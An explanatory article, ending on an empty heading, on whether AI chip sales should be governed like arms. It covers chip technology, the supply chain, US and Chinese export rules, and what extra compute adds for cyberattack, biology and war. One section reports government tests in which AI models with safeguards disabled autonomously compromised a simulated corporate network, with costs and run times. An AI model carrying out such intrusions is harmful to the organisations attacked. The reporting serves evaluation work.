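# Should the sale of AI chips be treated like the sale of arms?

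## What are AI chips, and why is selling them a security question?

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the many simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence requires. Businesses buy them to run chatbots, write software and design drugs. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the same chips to analyse images, plan operations or look for weaknesses in an adversary's computers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of the restrictions often compare the chips to arms or nuclear material, while sellers regard them as general computing equipment with a worldwide civilian market. Some legal scholars doubt that the restrictions serve their purpose. Steinfeld argues in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that they give Chinese firms and the state a stronger motive to build an industry that Washington cannot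 control.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Running it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times, and an AI chip is fast because it does many of these calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes two core components. The logic die, a piece of silicon containing many arithmetic units, does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and move it in and out of the logic die. If the memory is too slow, the arithmetic units sit unused. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

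Computing work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can perform roughly two thousand trillion of them a second at low numerical precision. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them to a common scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million Google chips that run 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's stock of compute, meaning the computing power available to train or run AI systems, had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The conversion uses each chip's specified peak speed, but memory and software can make a chip much slower in practice.

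Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to fit a large amount of data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The European Union's AI Act uses the same measure, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises this threshold because it stays fixed while the compute used for leading models doubles about every six months. A single H100 running at its peak rate would need some 160 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need six days, or several times that in practice, since no real training run keeps every chip at full speed. One chip is therefore not enough to train an advanced model, and the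 security question is largely about how many chips are sold.

Inference is running a model after it has been trained. Each answer takes very little computing compared with training, but every user and every task adds more. The chip first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's numbers each time, which takes fast memory. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes separate versions of its Ascend 950 for the two stages. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put in all of them. Both training and inference matter to a government that worries about a rival, because training compute affects what models the rival can build and inference compute affects how many copies it can run.

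### The supply chain, and where China stands in it

The AI chip industry depends on unusually few companies. Belfield compares it with the nuclear trade, where each of the dual-use goods on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. This is a large part of why governments turn to chips when they want to govern AI. Software and ideas spread easily, but compute, in Ansari's summary, is detectable because it needs big buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because a government can block access to the chips, and quantifiable because one can count operations.

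The supply chain starts with design, where Nvidia leads. AMD is its main American competitor in the open market, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. China also has capable designers. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) ranks Huawei first, followed by Cambricon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu. It judges the best Chinese chips closer on paper to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to what Nvidia sells now. Epoch AI similarly finds that Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100. Software is a further handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Chinese designers are gaining ground at home anyway. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two companies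 to dominate the domestic market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated.

Nvidia and AMD design their advanced chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies and packages them with the memory. It produces about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy. China's nearest equivalent is SMIC, which CEIAS places three to five years behind. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar work. But outsiders have underrated SMIC before. In 2023 it produced an advanced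 phone chip for Huawei even though American controls had blocked the equipment that specialists thought necessary, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

Getting that equipment is the hardest step for China. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. They cost more than $150 million each, and China cannot buy them. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which slows production and raises its cost.

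China has begun to build its own DUV machines. A Shanghai firm delivered its first five in the summer of 2026, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) also gives a rate of five a year, compared with 130 at ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that another machine, which SMIC is testing, contains lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it supplies lithography optics only to ASML. A Chinese start-up has shown a prototype of the light source for an EUV machine and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a usable EUV machine within a decade. One of them suspects that such announcements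 are meant partly to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless, which is a reason to discount them as evidence of progress.

Three companies supply nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. At the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out. Memory supply is currently Huawei's tightest constraint. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that reserve to run out in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as late as November, although Huawei was shipping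 memory under its own name without identifying the source. In response to the shortage, Huawei raised the indicated price of one Ascend card by 20% to 50% in two months, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that weaker chips and scarce memory limit Huawei to less than 4% of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026.

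Because AI chips are scarce, the seller's own country also has a stake in where each one goes. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, argues that every chip sent to China is one fewer for American AI companies, even if it is an older model such as Nvidia's H200, because making it uses the same limited manufacturing capacity. This argument would weaken if factories caught up with demand, but that would not affect the claim that the buyer might put the chips to military use.

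### Why a chip is hard to sort

Dual-use goods have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. AI as a whole is dual-use. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a discrete technology such as the submarine.

Many of the dual-use goods that export officials have dealt with for decades give some clue to their purpose. A warhead's heat shield has hardly any civilian buyers, and an engineer can usually tell what it is for from its shape and material. Some missile parts are harder to judge, such as gyroscopes, which airliners also need, but a part generally stays in the machine it was installed in. What an AI chip does depends on its software, which the owner can change within minutes. The same H200 can screen drug molecules in the morning and search for flaws in a power company's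 network in the afternoon, and an inspector would find no difference in the hardware. Its owner may also rent it over the internet to someone in another country.

Officials cannot sort chips by purpose, so they sort them by speed and customer, though neither is a good substitute. The fastest chips are the ones commercial AI companies want most, so a limit on speed also restricts a great deal of harmless business. The American government maintains that a Chinese customer's civilian status offers little assurance against military use. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it cited "civil-military fusion", a Chinese policy that the State Department defined as removing the barriers separating the defence industry from civilian research and commerce. Washington's description of the policy does not establish how many chips from any given shipment would reach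 the armed forces. Governments also worry, according to Belfield, that future AI systems may help malicious actors create cyber-weapons or even biological weapons. That danger could arise from a model trained by an entirely civilian company.

### Export control, non-proliferation and arms control

People who discuss chip sales often use these three terms as if they were interchangeable.

Export control is a national law that requires a licence to sell a listed good abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system and keeps lists of controlled products and restricted customers. Washington also claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, equipment or software. A government can tighten or relax such a law by itself. On 13 January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell H200-class chips to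 China and began to judge applications case by case, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack*.

Non-proliferation means keeping a technology from spreading to those who don't have it. The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while five countries may keep theirs.

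Arms control is an agreement between rivals that limits what each may build, hold or do. In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range ballistic missile launchers, and each relied on its own intelligence services to check on the other. Lamberth and Scharre use the term more broadly, to include non-proliferation treaties. The narrower sense is more useful for chips because it draws attention to whether the country asking for restraint accepts any itself.

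A ban on selling chips to China is an export control aimed at non-proliferation. China has not agreed to it, and has called the West's export curbs "technological terrorism", as Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reports. China breaks no promise when Huawei builds a better chip, and the United States has not accepted a limit on its own data centres in return. The ban therefore differs from SALT I, in which the United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to limit their own weapons. Even when several exporting countries coordinate their controls, as they do for missiles under the informal Missile Technology Control Regime, the agreement is among the sellers.

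Denying countries chips could in principle give way to something more like a treaty. Belfield has called the American controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime", and proposes to build on them with a Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that regulated advanced AI to an internationally certified standard could import the best chips. A government that joined would accept obligations in exchange for access, which no Chinese buyer of an H200 is asked to do today.

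Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control is most likely to succeed when few countries need to agree, the rules are clear, each party can check on the others, and the weapon is not especially valuable. AI chips meet some of these conditions better than most weapons do: a handful of companies make them, the chips can be counted, and two countries matter far more than the rest. But both governments value compute highly as a source of economic and military strength, and no clear rule separates a civilian chip from a military one. A sales ban also involves no reciprocity, which Lamberth and Scharre regard as the main reason that states keep arms-control agreements.

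## What may be sold to China today, and how did the rules get there?

As of 9 December 2026, American companies may apply for licences to sell China weaker chips and Nvidia's H200, which is from the generation before Blackwell. The Commerce Department judges each application separately. It still refuses nearly all sales of Blackwell chips. Since November, suppliers have also needed a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will rent out a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Congress may soon tighten these rules by law. The Chinese government also limits what its companies buy, and by June it had not approved any H200 imports.

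### The first thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. It said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

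An AI chip needed a licence for sale to China if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. The second threshold was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which matters because a training run spreads its work over thousands of chips. The A100 exchanged data at exactly that rate. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China without a licence.

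In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test. It kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the rule also required sellers to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold, and exempted chips for consumer products.

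The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever in the world it took delivery. BIS evidently thought that some sellers had missed or ignored this, because it restated the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), two and a half years after it took effect.

The Japan Times reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had arms control as a "second agenda" for the 2022 rules, beyond holding China back. Some officials hoped that without the chips, the Chinese military would slow its work on AI weapons, and governments would have time to agree on rules for AI in missiles, sensors and cyberweapons. This is the closest the American controls have come to an arms-control purpose. But the rules contained no offer to China and no end date or condition for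 lifting them, so any such agreement would have had to come from separate negotiations.

### A worldwide system that never took effect

Once direct sales to China needed a licence, the main worry became chips that reached Chinese users through other countries. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered nearly every country.

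The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains how the rule was meant to work. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. All other countries formed a middle group, in which each could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year, needed no licence. Large cloud companies could exceed the national caps if they met strict security standards, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

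The aim was to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries while leaving most ordinary trade alone. The system also gave Washington bargaining power, since a government that wanted more chips could offer better security in return. Chip companies protested, as did friendly countries in the middle group, such as India and Israel. Carnegie thought the basic design was sound but wanted more countries in the favoured group and a much lower limit on licence-free orders, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and place a small order through each.

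In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. When BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips would be diverted. That list fits fairly well with Carnegie's earlier warning that controlling one set of transit countries at a time would merely move the smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America.

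### The H20 and the H200

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 kept it just under the limits, but its fast memory made it more useful for inference than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell.

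The government reversed the April ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to talks over Chinese rare earths, and argued that selling China a fourth-best chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of these chips to China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licences. The deal was also hard to reconcile with the reason for the ban, because taking a share of the revenue doesn't keep chips out of supercomputers. The reversal can be justified only by Lutnick's argument about dependence, or by a judgement that the H20 was never much of a threat.

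On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government. The formal rule followed in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. Compute Law Blog gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's published specifications for its main chips compare with these limits as follows.

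| Nvidia chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | 2,000 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Presumed refusal until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The best chip that China could legally buy therefore became more than six times as powerful by this measure, although the licence comes with several conditions. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, set them out:

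- The seller must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments to China may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to users in the United States.
- The seller must identify the final users, restrict resale and disclose who will use the chips remotely.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive.

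Routing the chips through the United States turns the government's share into an import tax, which avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the H20 deal. The first two conditions protect American buyers from shortages. Only the third directly concerns military use, and Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can enforce it. Once the chips are in China, the owner can move them or hide the real user behind a shell company, and American officials have little power to investigate. The cap is easier to check, but by some estimates it would allow just under a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

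The administration again argued that, in the long term, Chinese companies would stay with American chips if they could buy them. Tang and Tran see no sign that the policy has slowed China's effort to replace those chips. Bresnick (2026) agrees in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. He argues that China's leaders identified chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and know that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, so a pause in the restrictions gives them no reason to stop subsidising their own industry. This is a good answer to the claim that sales will keep the Chinese government from building an alternative. It is less conclusive about companies, which might still prefer Nvidia's chips and software if Beijing let them choose.

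### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS said that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated this in 2014. No chip crossed a border, and the customer received no controlled software. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained language models on advanced American chips in third countries.

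The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that under the rule a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power (a combined TPP above 12 million) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement still applies after delivery, so an operator that first serves other customers and later takes on a large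 Chinese one also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or H200s. Even at their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, they would need about ten months to repeat the training of GPT-4, and much longer in practice. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch any serious attempt to train a leading model in one place, but high enough to leave small customers alone. A customer might instead try to split the work among several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, but separate rentals under different names would be harder to spot. Before the rule appeared, members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that the threshold would have to be about ten times lower to catch a user who could split a job among ten clusters. Cloud companies would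 then have to watch many more ordinary customers.

Data centres inside the United States are a separate difficulty, because renting out a chip that stays in the country does not export it. Tang and Tran's group thought it much simpler to attach conditions to chips going abroad, as BIS has done. Morrison Foerster calls some of the BIS rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

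### What the defence bill would change

All of these rules came from the executive branch, which can change them without a vote in Congress, as it did with the H20 and the H200. Many lawmakers want to make that harder. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which contains three measures on chips (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). As of 9 December the bill was not law, but the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

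The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips. It would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, a ban that, as described, would not cover the H200. The House version introduced in late 2025 would have given congressional committees 30 days to review a licence for such exports, similar to the period Congress already has to review large foreign arms sales.

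To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of their advanced chips after selling them. Unlike the other two measures, it would not itself narrow the range of products that companies may sell. If the tracking worked, it could make licensed sales easier to justify.

Under the Match Act, the United States would press its allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment in China, where manufacturers still depend on older foreign lithography machines. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, said negotiators had softened the measure. It would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may currently export to China. McGuire also said the bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access. If so, a later administration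 could not simply withdraw November's approach the way the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

Similar proposals have failed before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers first. Nvidia's position weakened in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for less than two weeks over a relationship with a businesswoman. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. According to The Business Times, the resulting criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law led lawmakers to back the three bills, which had been in preparation for months.

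In November, before the measures had passed, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that some Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared Washington would soon close off remote access.

### China's own restrictions

China appeals to free trade in objecting to the American controls, though it intervenes heavily in the same market. When the three bills were first added to the Senate's defence bill in July, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that the United States should "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

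Chinese regulators first targeted the H20. Within weeks of the American reversal in July 2025, they summoned Nvidia and asked whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. They took a similar approach to the H200. Tang and Tran cite reports that the authorities warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and sometimes approved purchases only if companies also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio.

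By June 2026, according to Bresnick, the Chinese government had told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories had to buy half of their tools domestically. Officials had also told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, and were considering allowing the H200 for "advanced AI research and development". This division makes sense for a country short of good chips, because it is easier to run inference on weaker hardware than to train a leading model on it. Under these policies, an American licence may not lead to a sale. Beijing can let in enough H200s to relieve a shortage and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

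China has also restricted materials that foreign manufacturers need. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. It extended the licensing rules to seven rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs. These metals are used in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce. Bresnick believes that the rare-earth controls frightened the Trump administration into a softer technology policy. Lutnick's remarks about the H20 support this view at least in part, since they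 show that Washington was willing to trade access to chips for access to minerals.

The latest Chinese proposal covers AI itself. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already published as open source or in research papers would be exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of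 the listed technologies in advance.

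## What could a rival do with more chips, and how much does a sale add?

A chip sale endangers the seller's country only if the buyer puts the chips into working data centres, trains or runs a capable model on them, and then uses the model for an attack, a weapon or a war. There is now strong evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and on war it is mostly indirect. How much a sale adds depends largely on how many chips the buyer already has. A million chips matter far more to a country that has two million than to one that has twenty million.

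### Cyberattack

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in.

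GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost of success as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

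The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. No defenders were watching the network, and alert staff might have stopped some of the attacks. The missing safeguards matter less when the concern is a rival state, because a government that trained its own model could leave them out.

Models have improved quickly at cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

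An attack that costs $168 uses about 56 hours on one H100, if the chip rents for about $3 an hour and the model's price roughly reflects the computing behind it. Ten thousand H100s could then support more than 4,000 such attacks a day. A state that already had a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore need few chips to attack a short list of targets. It would need many more to attack a large part of an economy at once, or to train the model in the first place.

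### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

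Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference to the main outcome. They may still have helped a little. Among participants with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though chance could explain that gap. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

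Nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the trial cannot show what the models of late 2026 would do. The danger it tested is also only loosely connected to chip sales to China, because the Chinese state has trained virologists and doesn't need a chatbot to teach beginners. The trial would be more relevant if a Chinese company trained a capable model and released it for anyone to download, since the company could not then stop a terrorist group from using it.

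### War

Armed forces already use AI to find targets and steer drones. In the Senate testimony *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a fellow of the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, mentions Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on strategic aircraft inside Russia. Feith does not say how much computing either operation used. Recognising an aircraft in a camera image takes a much smaller model than breaking into a network, so a ban on the best chips might do little to prevent attacks like Ukraine's. A large stock of chips would matter more for searching years of satellite images or intercepted messages.

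Some evidence suggests that Chinese institutions with military ties have obtained American chips. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the People's Liberation Army bought servers from Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers. Both universities were already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign customers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The universities' purchases are evidence of interest, but they don't show what the universities did with the servers or how much difference the chips made to any weapon.

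### How many chips each side has

Estimates of how many AI chips the United States and China have differ mainly in what they count. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China would have 4.6 million. The American total consists of 13.3 million chips at AI developers and the largest cloud companies, and about a million at smaller operators. The Chinese total consists of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia adapted for China, such as the A800 and the H20, and 1.9 million from Huawei.

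CSIS counts all chips equally, although an H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic as an H200. It also leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes the Chinese total too low. But it assumed that Nvidia would deliver chips as projected, and Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. Its figure for Huawei covers two years but still looks high. For 2025 alone, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put the number at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, cite these two estimates as an example of how much analysts disagree.

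Weighting the chips by performance makes the American lead larger. Phillips-Robins and Tan put it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

The gap in new production is wider. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s (a recent Blackwell chip) in 2026 and that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as much. Epoch AI's figure of less than 4% compares Huawei with Nvidia alone.

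| Source | United States | China | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, end of 2025 | 14.3 million chips | 4.6 million chips | Number of chips, regardless of speed; no smuggled chips or foreign clouds |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | Computing power, including chips China makes itself |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | About 75% of world total | 15% | Performance of AI computing clusters |
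| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | 9 to 12 times China's stock | – | Chips weighted by performance |
| Feith, production in 2026 | 6.89 million B300-equivalents | 62,000 to 160,000 | New chips only; for China, only Huawei's |

### What a million H200s would add

A sale of a million H200s is plausible. By some estimates the 50% cap on shipments would allow just under a million, while Phillips-Robins and Tan think it could allow as many as two million. They add that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million.

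By CSIS's count, a million H200s would increase China's stock of chips by about 22%. That understates the increase in computing power, because the H200 is much faster than most of the chips already there. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's compute, which would put the total at about two million. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has faster memory, so a million of them would increase China's compute by about 50%.

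Huawei could not supply the equivalent of a million H200s in a year. Even if one B300 does the work of four H200s, a million H200s do the work of 250,000 B300s, well above the Institute for Progress's highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2026.

The same sale can also be measured in training runs. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that a real training run achieves 40% of that. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the calculation is:

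1,000,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2,600,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about fifty times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and developers have used far more compute since. If the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled every six months, one such run would now take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and occupy all million chips for three and a half months. The sale would let China train about three leading models a year if the buyers pooled every chip and used none for inference. In practice, several companies would split the chips and use much of their capacity to serve customers.

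### Does China already have enough?

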